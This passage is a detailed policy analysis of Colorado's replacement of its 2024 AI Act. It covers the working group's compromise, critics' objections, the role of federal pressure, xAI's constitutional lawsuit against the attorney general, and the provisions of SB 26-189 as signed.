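Polis announced that the group had reached "a unanimous agreement". The members had agreed that the draft was good enough to send to the legislature, but not on all of its contents. Coltrain and Klamann reported that nearly every participant had also voted for "targeted revisions", meaning that they wanted amendments, though not necessarily the same ones. Adam Burrows, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Range Ventures, was one of the few who voted for the draft as it stood. The Colorado Technology Association's president said the association had voted yes with changes in mind.

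The working group barely reached agreement. It had repeatedly put off its final vote while it argued over late issues such as a full exemption for hospitals and insurers. Members were still negotiating the night before the announcement, when Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce suggested another delay. Furman told the Denver Post that the framework "isn't a completely finished product". Anaya Robinson, who represented the ACLU of Colorado in the group, called the path from there "clear as mud".

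The proposal faced difficulty partly because no legislators had helped write it. Representative Titone told StateScoop that the group had deliberately excluded them because of open-meeting laws (*Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state's 2024 law*). Titone called the draft a good starting point but noted the "many caveats" behind the yes votes (KUNC, *AI policy group makes recommendations*, 2026). Senator Rodriguez told the same KUNC reporter that "the devil's in the details". He wanted consumers to have access to the decision and a chance to correct it, and he wanted strong enforcement.

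Business members were the most pleased. Adam Burrows called the 2024 Act's reporting rules "massive, unnecessary and pointless burdens" and the replacement "much more surgical". The Sum & Substance reported that Furman particularly liked the liability rules and the absence of a new private right of action. The 2024 Act had not let individuals sue either. Schools liked the proposal because it let them use the procedures they already followed under federal student privacy law. Roger Gose, technology director for the Garfield County school district, said in The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026) that small and medium-sized districts lacked the staff to comply with the 2024 Act.

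Consumer and civil rights members responded more favorably than the size of the cuts might suggest. Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project, a member of the group, saw "real progress toward fairer technology accountability". Molina's colleague Sam Gilman had acted as a go-between for the two sides, along with Adam Burrows. Burrows said liability and enforcement had taken hundreds of hours.

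The ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado AFL-CIO had given up a lot in the proposal. Both had signed a 2024 letter from the Public Interest Coalition, whose slides for legislators, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, listed impact assessments, direct notice and a broad definition of covered systems among the features it liked in that law. In May 2026 PART, a wider coalition that included both groups, said it was "cautiously optimistic" about the bill based on the proposal, according to KUNC's *Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology* (2026).

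### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism came in May, while legislators were considering the bill. Its sponsor, Rodriguez, told The Gazette (2026) that the bill was "98%" based on the group's proposal, so most of the objections apply to both. However, legislators later shortened the period for curing violations.

Critics complained most sharply about losing the impact assessments. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the new approach "puts it more on the individual" instead of making sure systems are safe before anyone uses them. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, argued that assessments can catch bias before it keeps someone from getting a loan or medical care. She accepted that they might burden small companies, "but that doesn't mean they're not good". Both spoke to the Denver Post, whose article also ran in the Miami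 Herald as *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026).

Rodriguez replied that start-ups and their investors had objected most to the assessments, because large AI companies could comply more easily. He did not dispute that the assessments were useful and would have liked to keep them, but he thought that insisting would break the agreement. His reply leaves open whether the group could have kept them for large companies alone, as the 2024 Act had largely done for deployers.

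Jim Samuel, who studies AI at Rutgers University, defended the new approach, arguing that bias in data is unavoidable because people are biased, that tampering with the data would have unintended consequences, and that transparency is the better protection. If a lender rejected his credit application, he said, "I need to have an explanation for why." But the March proposal had removed the requirement to give reasons. An assessment also doesn't have to involve changing the data. It can show that a rule like the one on employment gaps predicts nothing, and the company can then delete the rule.

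Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines* pointed out that the proposal's wording did not seem to guarantee human review. Deployers would have to explain how to request a review only "if available". Companies and educational institutions had made the case for this limit, warning that appeals under the 2024 Act would tie up most of their staff. That concern is reasonable for an employer that rejects 460 applicants for one job, but the proposal applied the same limit to a landlord with two applicants and gave no guidance on when a review is too burdensome.

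Dennis Dougherty, the Colorado AFL-CIO's executive director, objected to the right to cure. His federation and other groups asked for its removal, arguing that it kept the state from holding bad actors accountable, according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. The March text partly meets this objection, since it denied the right to companies that knowingly or repeatedly broke the law. Some violations are also harder to cure than others. A retailer can post a missing notice within 90 days, but it can't easily give a rejected applicant a fair chance at a job that someone else now holds.

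Representative Javier Mabrey was disappointed that consumers and workers could not sue under the bill. They could still bring discrimination claims under existing law, but if a company never sent the required explanation, they would have to rely on the attorney general to act. Representative Jennifer Bacon, a sponsor of the bill, said, "This is not a leap. But this is a hop," and conceded that more discussion was needed.

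Supporters warned legislators that significant amendments would undo the group's agreement, as Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026) reported. They gave this answer to nearly every request for a change. They were probably right, given how the 2025 talks had ended, but that is not evidence of whether a particular change would have improved the law.

Dougherty seems to have accepted the bargain without much enthusiasm. In 2024, his federation had signed a letter noting that other states were looking to Colorado's law as a model (Consumer Federation of America, 2024). He told legislators that the replacement "may be the best we can do right now" and that other states should not copy it.

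## How far federal pressure shaped the proposal

Dougherty did not say why a weaker law was the best Colorado could do. Federal pressure is one possible reason, but the governor, the attorney general and much of the business lobby had wanted a different law well before the December order.

There are three plausible accounts of the rewrite, and each implies something different about the drafts.

- The December order drove the rewrite. In that case the provisions Trump attacked should have survived in Colorado's drafts until 11 December and vanished afterwards, and the group should have kept little that Washington disliked.
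- Colorado's own stalemate, compliance costs and business opposition drove it. In that case the main cuts should already appear in bills from before the order, and later changes should settle arguments that Coloradans were already having.
- Federal pressure hurried the talks and strengthened one side without setting the direction. In that case the main cuts should again predate the order, but one side should have conceded more after it than before, or a deal should have become possible that wasn't possible in 2025.

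### What the bills of 2025 had already dropped

Legislators wrote several replacements for the 2024 Act before Trump signed his order. SB 25-318 came in April 2025. For the August special session, Rodriguez drafted a "Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act", which became SB 25B-004 (Colorado General Assembly, *Concerning Measures Effective No Later Than June 30, 2026, to Increase Transparency*, 2025). Representatives Lindstedt and Carter sponsored a rival bill, HB 25B-1008. The table compares the three bills, as first written, with the March proposal.

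| Feature | SB 25-318 (April 2025) | SB 25B-004 (August 2025) | HB 25B-1008 (August 2025) | March proposal (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | None | None | None | None |
| Phrase "algorithmic discrimination" | Kept, redefined | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Impact assessments | Kept, for fewer systems | None, but developers analyse legal risks | None | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | None | None | None | None |
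| Liability | No new rule | Joint and several | Existing law, applied to developers | By relative fault |
| Right to cure | Seven days, as a defence only | None | None | 90 days |
| Notice before a decision | Direct to the person | Direct to the person | Only if the system communicates with the person | Link or public notice is enough |
| Explanation afterwards | Main reasons | The 20 most influential characteristics | None | Role of the software |
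| Human review | On some appeals | None | None | If commercially reasonable |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Yes | Yes, for generative AI | Yes, sometimes only on request | None |

Every replacement bill in the table omitted the duty of reasonable care, starting with one by the 2024 Act's own sponsors. The Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) dates that bill to 28 April 2025. Trump had signed his order against disparate impact liability only five days earlier, which left very little time to write a 36-page bill in response. The legislature's task force had already reported in February that its members could not agree on whether to have the duty.

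SB 25-318 kept impact assessments but would have required far fewer of them. It would have required them only where software made the decision "without meaningful human involvement", so a system would have been exempt if a manager weighed its scores and could overrule them. A separate exemption covered software used only to recruit outside candidates. The Denver retailer, with 200 employees, could have used this exemption until the end of March 2030 if it used the software as intended and passed on any suitable impact assessment from the software company. During that time, it also would not have had to give applicants the notices that the March proposal required.

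This was Rodriguez's opening offer. According to the Colorado General Assembly's record of the 5 May hearing, he handed out an amendment to replace the whole text shortly before he asked the committee to shelve the bill.

By August both rival bills had also dropped impact assessments, risk-management programmes and the phrase "algorithmic discrimination". Another bill, HB 25B-1009, would have limited consequential decisions to employment and public safety, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025).

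Consumer advocates had accepted much of this too. Government Technology reported that more than 50 civil society organisations, including the ACLU of Colorado and the Center for Democracy & Technology, supported the Sunshine Act. The groups were willing to trade away the duty that Trump would attack four months later, but the bill would still have made developers and deployers jointly liable and given people detailed information about how software was used to judge them. They blamed corporate "intransigence" for the lack of a deal.

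The December order cannot have caused the most important cuts. Earlier federal actions are harder to rule out. The House passed its moratorium in May and the AI Action Plan threatened states' funding in July, both before the August bills. Those bills might have been a little less drastic without that pressure. Only the removal of the duty of care and of the reports to the attorney general clearly predates the federal campaign against state AI laws.

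### What changed after 11 December

The remaining differences between the August bills and the March proposal are the places to look for the order's influence.

The change most likely to reflect federal pressure is the omission of an analysis that the Sunshine Act would have required from developers. They would have had to tell each deployer whether foreseeable uses or misuses of a system risked breaking Colorado's consumer protection or anti-discrimination laws, and what they had done to reduce the risk. A developer that found such a risk might have changed its model, which is close to what Trump complained about. The working group's proposal required developers to disclose only known risks. This fits the order, but it also fits what developers wanted, and HB 25B-1008 had not required the analysis either.

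The group also weakened the explanations that people would receive. Under the Sunshine Act, the retailer's rejected applicant would have received a list of the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the software's output, which would probably have shown that her employment gap counted against her. The March proposal did not guarantee her an explanation that specific.

That cut could be a response to Trump's order, which told the Commerce Department to look for state disclosure rules that might violate the First Amendment. But the working group kept the developer's documentation, the notice before a decision and the 30-day explanation, all of which are compelled disclosures. Its proposal still consisted mostly of disclosure rules, which suggests it wasn't trying to satisfy Washington on this point.

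The March proposal was the first to drop the rule that companies must tell people when they are dealing with AI. All the bills in the table had kept some version of it. The proposal covered only technology that helps make decisions about individuals, so an ordinary customer-service chatbot fell outside its scope. That is enough to explain the omission, but it doesn't rule out that the order was also a consideration.

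Colorado's own politics explain the new liability rule and the right to cure better than federal pressure does. The order did not address how developers and deployers should share the cost of a violation. The August deal had collapsed over that question, and dividing liability by fault was an obvious way to revive it. The right to cure was already on the task force's list of disputes in February 2025.

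Two of the Colorado AI Policy Working Group's changes went against Trump's order. The group extended protection to people living elsewhere who sought opportunities in Colorado, although Trump objected to state laws that reach beyond the state's borders. It also included human review, which both August bills had left out.

If the working group had been mainly worried about federal pressure, it could have used HB 25B-1008 as a safer model. According to the Colorado General Assembly's text of that bill, a company would have had to give advance notice only if its system communicated with a consumer to provide or deny something such as a job or a loan. Software that scored résumés without communicating with applicants would have required no notice. The working group chose a considerably more demanding law three months after the president had called for minimal burdens.

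### What the participants said about Washington

Polis already had federal policy in mind before the president's order. When he convened the group in October, he wrote that "Colorado should not go it alone", according to The Denver Gazette's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025). The order gave him another reason to seek changes to the law, which he had wanted since 2024.

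The Colorado Politics report linking the group's bill to the broadband money is still the best evidence that the order affected the governor's thinking. Five days later, Axios wrote that Colorado's policymakers were "committed to a fix rather than bowing to federal pressure", but that was the reporter's judgement, so Colorado Politics's account of the governor's own motive deserves more weight. But that account concerns why Polis wanted a bill in 2026, not why the group's members wrote this one.

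Weiser's position barely changed after the order. Before it, Broadband Breakfast quoted him complaining that the 2024 bill had "moved through very quickly" at the end of the session. Afterwards, he still favoured fixing the law rather than repealing it.

Representative Titone called the order "a bunch of hot air" in Westword's *States Will Keep Pushing AI Laws Despite Trump’s Efforts to Stop Them*. She said legislators would carry on unless federal law actually preempted them. Her remarks are good evidence of her own views, and she wanted developers to disclose more. They are weaker evidence of what the group thought, because neither she nor Rodriguez was a member.

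The Colorado Technology Association told KUNC that it was reviewing Trump's executive order on state AI laws, that Colorado should not stand alone, and that it wanted to preserve the state's competitiveness (*Trump cites Colorado in new executive order banning states from creating 'cumbersome'*, 2025). The association had made similar arguments against the Act since 2024.

In March, the members emphasised compromise. Furman told The Sum & Substance that long discussion of each dispute had produced the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's deal with "divergent groups". The site also reported that the group had studied "national policy trends", but did not specify whether these were federal proposals or other states' laws. None of the business, consumer and civil liberties members quoted by Coltrain and Klamann attributed any part of the proposal to federal pressure. On 16 March, the day before the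 proposal's release, the Washington Post reported that the administration was working with House Republicans to block state AI rules.

The groups' silence about federal pressure is weak evidence that it didn't shape the proposal. A civil rights group has little to gain from announcing that it gave way to Trump, and a business group that wants legislators to respect a compromise has no reason to suggest that one side signed under pressure.

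Rodriguez, who was by then sponsoring the bill based on the proposal, made the clearest statement about federal influence in May. According to News From The States, he described the bill as a response to the reality that the Trump administration had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI". He was unhappy that the bill was less comprehensive than his 2024 Act. Kiowa County Press ran the same story under the headline *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, which points to business lobbying instead.

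Both causes may be real, but Rodriguez was explaining why he had agreed to replace his own law, and blaming Washington and wealthy opponents made that easier. He also spoke after xAI and the Justice Department had gone to court in April. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors said repealing the 2024 Act would end that case. The lawsuit gave legislators a reason to pass the bill, one that the working group did not have when it wrote the proposal.

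Other explanations from that month concerned Colorado itself. Senator James Coleman attributed the bill to "years of work to find the right policy framework for Colorado" in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. According to Wilson (2026), Polis told business leaders on 19 May that it was difficult for "a small to mid-sized state" to assert itself in a way that "cuts us off from opportunity". He was worried about economic isolation, which can happen without any threat from the president.

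### What commentators inferred

Outside observers were more inclined to see federal influence. PYMNTS, drawing on an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, wrote in *Colorado Eying Possible Do-Over of Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the lighter approach "appears designed in part to mitigate preemption risk". It also described the broadband money as an incentive and the timing as "closely tied" to events in Washington.

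The claim that federal pressure shaped the proposal is an inference from the proposal's partial fit with federal priorities. Much of that comparison is with the White House framework, which came out after the members had finished the proposal.

National Law Review attributed the effort to replace the Act "in part" to pressure from the Trump administration. It was describing the situation after the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit, when federal pressure was greater than anything the working group had faced.

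Some accounts explain the proposal largely without the order. Covington's *Colorado officials push to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026) described the March proposal as the latest stage of a "multi-year effort" to reform the law before its start date. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026) traced the working group to objections from technology firms, venture capitalists and business leaders.

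### Colorado's own pressures

Colorado's legislators had themselves set the firmest deadline in the talks, the 2024 Act's start date of 30 June 2026. Their session would end in mid-May, and if they passed nothing by then, the Act would take effect as written. According to Coltrain and Klamann, Polis had signed the Act on the broad understanding that its rules would be a "cudgel" to force later changes.

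The group's pace followed the legislative calendar. The Sum & Substance reported that the group met more often once the 2026 session began in January. The federal order's main deadlines fell on 11 March, but the members were still negotiating five days later, so they do not seem to have been trying to finish before the Commerce Department acted.

Business opposition became more visible in February 2026, when Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, announced it would move its headquarters from Denver to Miami. Goodland's *Polis Backs New AI Framework To Replace Controversial 2024 Law* describes a multi-billion-dollar technology company, evidently Palantir, that cited Colorado's AI rules as a concern and compared them to the European Union's AI Act. Legislators noticed the move, and on 18 February Senator Baisley joked on the Senate floor that a bill to decriminalise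 sex work would provide a replacement industry.

The 2024 Act probably doesn't explain the move. It applied to anyone doing business in Colorado, so a developer that moved its head office to Florida would still be subject to it if it kept selling covered systems to Colorado customers. A company can also cite a law as a concern without leaving because of it. The announcement came too late to explain the proposal's overall direction, but it could have helped the business members in the last month of talks by giving them a prominent example of the departures they had been predicting.

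People had complained about compliance costs from the beginning. Adam Burrows, the venture capitalist in the group, told Coltrain and Klamann that his firm worked with dozens of companies and that the 2024 Act would have affected all of them. Such statements show why investors opposed the law, but they do not measure what it would have cost.

Polis probably mattered more than any single company. He formed the group on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, according to Kiowa County Press, and chose its members. Coltrain and Klamann reported that earlier proposals had failed as he worried that strict rules would drive the industry out of Colorado or put the state at a disadvantage.

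The effect of Trump's executive order is hard to isolate because Governor Jared Polis had already made some of the same objections in his 2024 signing letter. A proposal that satisfied Polis would have looked like a concession to Washington even if the order had not influenced the people who drafted it.

### Bargaining behind closed doors

The best argument for federal influence is that it helped Colorado reach a deal at all. Negotiations failed in May and August 2025, then succeeded in March 2026, after the December order. But other things had changed too. The new group had five months and a facilitator, it excluded legislators and lobbyists, and its members knew that joint liability had already caused one agreement to collapse. Three attempts are too few to separate the effect of the order from the effects of these other changes.

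The order may have weakened the consumer side by making it riskier to go without a deal. If there was no deal, the 2024 Act would take effect on 30 June, which suited the groups that liked it and gave businesses a reason to compromise. After 11 December, letting the Act take effect also risked a federal lawsuit and the loss of broadband money.

The concessions are consistent with this. Compared with the Sunshine Act, consumer groups lost joint liability, the developer's legal-risk analysis and the list of 20 characteristics, and they accepted a right to cure. In return they got human review and limits on indemnity clauses. But after what happened in August, they would have faced heavy pressure to give up joint liability in any case.

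The order could also have made agreement harder. A developer who expected the federal government to block the 2024 Act had less reason to bargain over a replacement, and Forseth's complaint in December that developers felt emboldened suggests some were thinking this way. But Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) told clients that the order's practical impact was "likely to be limited" in the short and medium term and that they should expect states to keep enforcing their laws. Cooley's *Showdown* (2025) suggested Colorado's leaders might be willing to challenge the administration. Businesses that expected the state to enforce the Act still needed a deal before 30 June.

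The December order very likely did not set the rewrite's direction, given the 2025 bills. Federal pressure probably had some effect on the bargaining, since the governor's office reportedly mentioned the broadband money within a day of the signing. Any estimate of the size of that effect is close to guesswork, and no good evidence shows that the order added or removed any particular clause.

Dated copies of the ten drafts before "Kilo" would be the most useful further evidence of federal influence. If a November draft still required developers to analyse their legal risks and a January draft did not, the case for federal influence would be much stronger. If no draft ever included that requirement, very little of the proposal could still be attributed to the executive order.

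## The xAI lawsuit and the new law, April and May 2026

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Attorney General Weiser in federal court in Denver, asking the court to block the 2024 Act. xAI makes Grok, a general-purpose chatbot that it also sells to businesses. The Act, which only the attorney general could enforce, was still due to take effect on 30 June. The working group had released its proposal about three weeks before the lawsuit, but no legislator had yet introduced it as a bill.

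xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes Colorado's own leaders against the law. It quotes Polis's signing letter, Weiser's August 2025 remark that the bill was "really problematic", and a June 2024 statement in which Polis, Weiser and Senator Rodriguez said they wanted to revise it. It also quotes the December order's sentence about false results.

To sue, xAI had to show the Act applied to it. It argued that Grok was a high-risk system because customers can use it to screen résumés and speed up mortgage decisions. It added that each violation could cost $20,000. It challenged only the duties of developers, since it did not consider itself a deployer.

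xAI's terms of service weaken this argument for the public chatbot, because they forbid consumers to use Grok for "high-stakes automated decisions" in areas such as credit, jobs and housing. The duty of reasonable care covered only a product's intended and contracted uses, so a large part of the duty may not have applied to the public chatbot. But the terms for business customers do not expressly ban this use, and xAI said companies in health care, law and finance already used Grok to help with decisions.

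Colorado has not filed an answer, because the court suspended the case before one was due, and no judge has ruled on any of the claims. Counterarguments to xAI's claims therefore have to come from the Act's text, xAI's own statements and earlier court decisions.

### Free speech

xAI argued that building an AI model is a form of expression. A developer chooses the training data, decides which answers to reward, and writes the instructions that the model receives with every question. The complaint gives the example of a developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets and trains a model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, not Nikola Jokić, as the best basketball player. xAI said it trains Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking" and that the Act would make it redesign Grok to promote Colorado's views on fairness. It added that Grok's users have a right to receive its unaltered answers.

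The Supreme Court has extended free speech protection to video games and to the way social media companies select posts. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state usually has to show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. xAI argued that the Act restricted speech in this way, since its duties applied when Grok assessed a job applicant but not when it wrote about protein folding. xAI also accused Colorado of favouring one viewpoint by exempting efforts to increase diversity.

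The basketball example also shows what is wrong with this argument. The duty of care covered outputs that businesses used to decide who got a job or a loan, not Grok's answers about Jokić. A state can regulate a decision even if someone carries it out in words. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without being a law about speech. A score that keeps an applicant off an interview list is more like that sign than like an essay, because it carries out a hiring decision.

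xAI had a better point about the Act's breadth. "Substantial factor" included using AI to generate "any content" about a person that served as a basis for a decision. xAI suggested that this could cover a judge's AI-made spreadsheet of applicants' law schools and grades. A court could have read the Act more narrowly, but a developer would have had to wait for that ruling.

In its complaint, xAI also overstated what the duty required, claiming that it could comply only by altering Grok's training data, internal structure or fine-tuning. The company could instead have excluded hiring and lending from its business contracts, as its consumer terms already did, or shown customers how to test their own use of Grok.

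In a separate claim, xAI challenged the law's disclosure rules, which required developers to tell customers, the public and sometimes the attorney general how they dealt with the risk of algorithmic discrimination. Forcing a company to speak can violate the First Amendment, but under *Zauderer* (1985), courts are more lenient about rules that require factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech. xAI argued that this leniency applies only to misleading advertising. It also argued that algorithmic discrimination is controversial, because scholars disagree about how to measure it and courts are hearing lawsuits over it.

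This claim was probably xAI's strongest under the First Amendment. A developer could not report its discrimination risks without applying Colorado's definition of discrimination. But the Act also required plainer information, such as a summary of the training data and instructions for using the product. In its complaint, xAI accepts that courts have treated instructions for safe product use as purely factual. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend a California law on disclosing training data while xAI challenged it, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026).

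### Interstate commerce and vagueness

The Act protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI gave the example of a health care company with no offices in Colorado that uses Grok, which is developed in California, in a medical decision about a Coloradan visiting one of its clinics. xAI argued that Colorado would then be regulating a transaction entirely outside its borders. It cited a 2022 decision in which a federal appeals court rejected a Minnesota law because the law covered bullion sales to Minnesotans anywhere in the world.

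That is a serious objection to one use of the Act, but not to the whole Act. The passage xAI quoted from *Ross*, the 2023 pork case, concerns laws that regulate out-of-state transactions "by those with no connection to the State". The 2024 Act covered only developers doing business in Colorado, and xAI acknowledged that it had customers there. A court could have refused to apply the Act to the travelling patient but still applied it to software that a Denver retailer uses on local applicants.

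xAI also claimed that the Act's burden on commerce far outweighed its benefits, the test from *Pike*. It said it would have to change its products nationwide and perhaps retrain Grok, but did not estimate the cost. It called the benefits speculative because Colorado's legislature had made no findings that AI systems discriminate.

This argument is hard to reconcile with xAI's free speech argument. To show that the Act had little benefit, xAI said that federal statutes and their Colorado counterparts "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes". But in its free speech argument, it had described such statutes as precise laws against intentional discrimination and offered them as a milder alternative. If existing law already covers outcomes, the Act's duty of care added less burden than xAI claimed.

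xAI's vagueness claim relied on the constitutional rule that a law must give fair notice of what it requires. The company objected that the Act did not define "reasonable care" or explain how credible a report of discrimination must be before a developer has to pass it on. It also asked whether "historical discrimination" included nineteenth-century prejudice against Irish and Italian immigrants.

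Courts already apply the reasonable care standard in negligence cases, and they tolerate more uncertainty in civil laws regulating business than in criminal laws. The attorney general could also have issued rules to clarify the terms. The question about historical discrimination is harder to answer, but that phrase appeared only in an exemption, so a company unsure of its meaning could have avoided relying on the exemption.

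### The Justice Department joins in

xAI's last claim was that the Act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It argued that Colorado offered developers an unconstitutional choice. They could leave their models alone and risk liability for any disparate impact, or build systems to increase diversity and escape the duty of care.

But the exemption applied only when the "sole purpose" was to widen a pool of people. xAI itself describes Grok as a general-purpose product, so Grok could hardly have qualified. If a retailer used Grok both to advertise jobs to groups that rarely applied and to score applicants, xAI would still have had its duties for the scoring.

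On 24 April the federal government joined the case on this claim. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets it join an equal protection lawsuit if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance, which the acting attorney general did. According to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), Weiser did not oppose the request, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. The Justice Department did not join xAI's other claims, including those about interstate commerce, although the December order had listed commerce first among its grounds for suing.

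xAI had challenged only the rules for developers, but the department also attacked those for deployers. It argued that the Act made deployers monitor their results and correct disparities "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". Since some disparities are inevitable, it continued, companies would adjust their systems to remove them, until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reported its conclusion that developers would have to "discriminate based on race, sex, religion, and other protected characteristics". Brett Shumate, who heads the department's Civil Division, repeated the December order's phrase about "false results" in the Justice Department's announcement.

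The word "unlawful" in the Act's definition is not a full answer to this argument, because companies had to act on risks before any court had ruled on them. But comparing results by race or sex does not in itself treat anyone differently. Even in *Ricci*, where the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding its firefighters' exam results, the majority wrote that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. Most of what the 2024 Act required before a system's first use resembles that kind of planning. The annual checks were more vulnerable to the department's objection, because by then a company would know which groups had done badly, as New Haven did.

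The Act's definition also covered the cruder fix of adjusting scores by group, because that is differential treatment. The department's reasoning would also threaten much older laws. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions. Colorado could have argued that the word "unlawful" kept its Act within that limit.

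The department also objected to the diversity exemption, which it said permitted discrimination. The exemption was probably the Act's weakest point, because courts may closely examine a law that excuses unequal treatment for some purposes and not others, and the legislature had given no reasons for the distinction. Colorado could have replied that the exemption did not require anyone to prefer one group, and that federal and state civil rights laws still applied to companies that did.

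A court could have struck down that provision and kept the rest of the 2024 Act. The Supreme Court did something similar in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), a case that xAI cited for another purpose. It found an exception to the federal ban on robocalls unconstitutional, struck out the exception and kept the ban.

### The order of 27 April

On the day the federal government joined the case, the parties asked the court to suspend it. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April. His order has two main terms:

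- xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement while the case continues, within 28 days of the final adoption of rules implementing the 2024 Act or its replacement. It can amend its complaint at the same time.
- Weiser may not start an investigation or other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. This covers the 2024 Act and any law that replaced or amended it during the 2026 session.

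Suppose Weiser adopted final rules on 15 December 2026. xAI would have until 12 January to file its motion. If the court ruled on 1 April, the order would bar state enforcement over conduct through 15 April. A retailer that sent no notices from January to mid-April would never face state enforcement for those months, even if xAI lost, but it could for violations from 16 April onwards.

xAI had asked the court to stop Weiser from enforcing the Act "against xAI". The order has no such limit, so on its face Weiser had agreed not to enforce the law against anyone. A company outside the lawsuit might have trouble asking the court to hold him to that, but he would still be disobeying the order if he pursued one. The order also sets no deadline for the court's ruling, and does not specify what happens if xAI drops the case.

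Chung gave practical reasons for the pause: it would save the parties money, nobody in the case opposed it, and it would not harm people outside the case. He did not find any part of the Act unconstitutional. A job applicant denied an explanation might dispute that the pause harms nobody outside the case. Weiser did not concede any of xAI's claims, but his agreement to the pause partly supports Bullock's doubt in December about whether anyone would defend the law.

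The order also meant that, if legislators failed to agree, the Act could take effect on 30 June with no penalty for ignoring it, perhaps for many months. Businesses therefore no longer needed a deal before that date, which weakened the consumer groups' position just before the replacement bill appeared. Rocky Mountain Voice, a Colorado news site, wrote that the important date was now 13 May, when the legislative session ended, rather than 30 June.

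### Thirteen days from introduction to signature

Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May, four days after the order. The other lead sponsors were Senate President James Coleman and Representatives Monica Duran and Jennifer Bacon, all Democrats. Senator Mark Baisley, the Republican who had tried in August to repeal the 2024 Act, also put his name to the bill. So did Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored that Act.

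According to the Colorado General Assembly's record, the Senate passed the bill 34–1 on 7 May and the House passed it 57–6 on 9 May. On 12 May, the day before the session ended, the Senate accepted the House's changes, again by 34–1. Polis signed the bill on 14 May.

The sponsors expected the repeal to end the lawsuit, but the April order does not guarantee this, because it covers replacement laws and allows xAI to amend its complaint. The case was still open in mid-November, and the only docket entries since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal.

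The bill's main provisions came from the March proposal, which predated the lawsuit. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason the bill passed by such large majorities, since the governor, much of the business lobby and several consumer groups already supported the compromise. The lawsuit may still have discouraged legislators from letting another session end without a deal.

### What changed after March

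The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the signed text of the 2026 Act, keeps nearly everything in the March proposal. It does not require impact assessments or impose a duty of reasonable care.

The main change was to the right to cure. The March proposal gave companies 90 days to fix a violation, and the 2026 Act gives them 60. The right still does not protect companies that knowingly or repeatedly break the law. It expires on 1 January 2030, after which the attorney general can sue without warning.

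The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's draft included the right to cure, as Covington also noted in March, although The Gazette reported that the group had left it out. Adam Burrows, a venture capitalist who had voted for the March draft, told The Gazette that he was comfortable with the bill except for its handling of the right to cure. He thought a start-up founded two years later should have the same chance to correct its mistakes as any other business.

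The attorney general has to offer a chance to cure only if the office considers a cure possible, so a retailer that has already given the job to someone else may not get one. But the Act lets the attorney general sue if a company fails to cure in time, which implies that a company that does cure avoids a lawsuit. Under the March proposal, the state could still have sought a court order against a company that had cured. From January 2028, the attorney general must also report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies used their chance to cure.

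The terms for health care changed less. Covington read the March proposal as exempting hospitals and other organizations covered by the federal health privacy law only if they told patients they used such technology. The 2026 Act exempts these organizations from most of its rules, except when they act as employers, and requires the notice separately. A health care provider gets the exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado, so a clinic in another state that treats Coloradans by video must comply in full. Medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration are also exempt.

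The 2026 Act keeps the March proposal's terms for insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms. Any other insurer must explain adverse decisions as the Act requires. The state's insurance commissioner can write new rules about what insurers must tell consumers.

The definition of a developer includes companies that make or sell a covered system, companies that substantially change another product into one, and makers of components designed for such systems. It excludes a business that builds a tool only for its own use, though that business still has a deployer's duties. It also excludes the maker of a component that somebody else built into a covered system without the maker's knowledge.

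Legislators changed little after 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's text of the bill as introduced already included the 60-day period and the 2030 expiry, so the sponsors made those changes before the hearings. One later amendment gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the new law would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is little staff time for a law that covers hiring, lending and housing statewide and that only the attorney general's office enforces.

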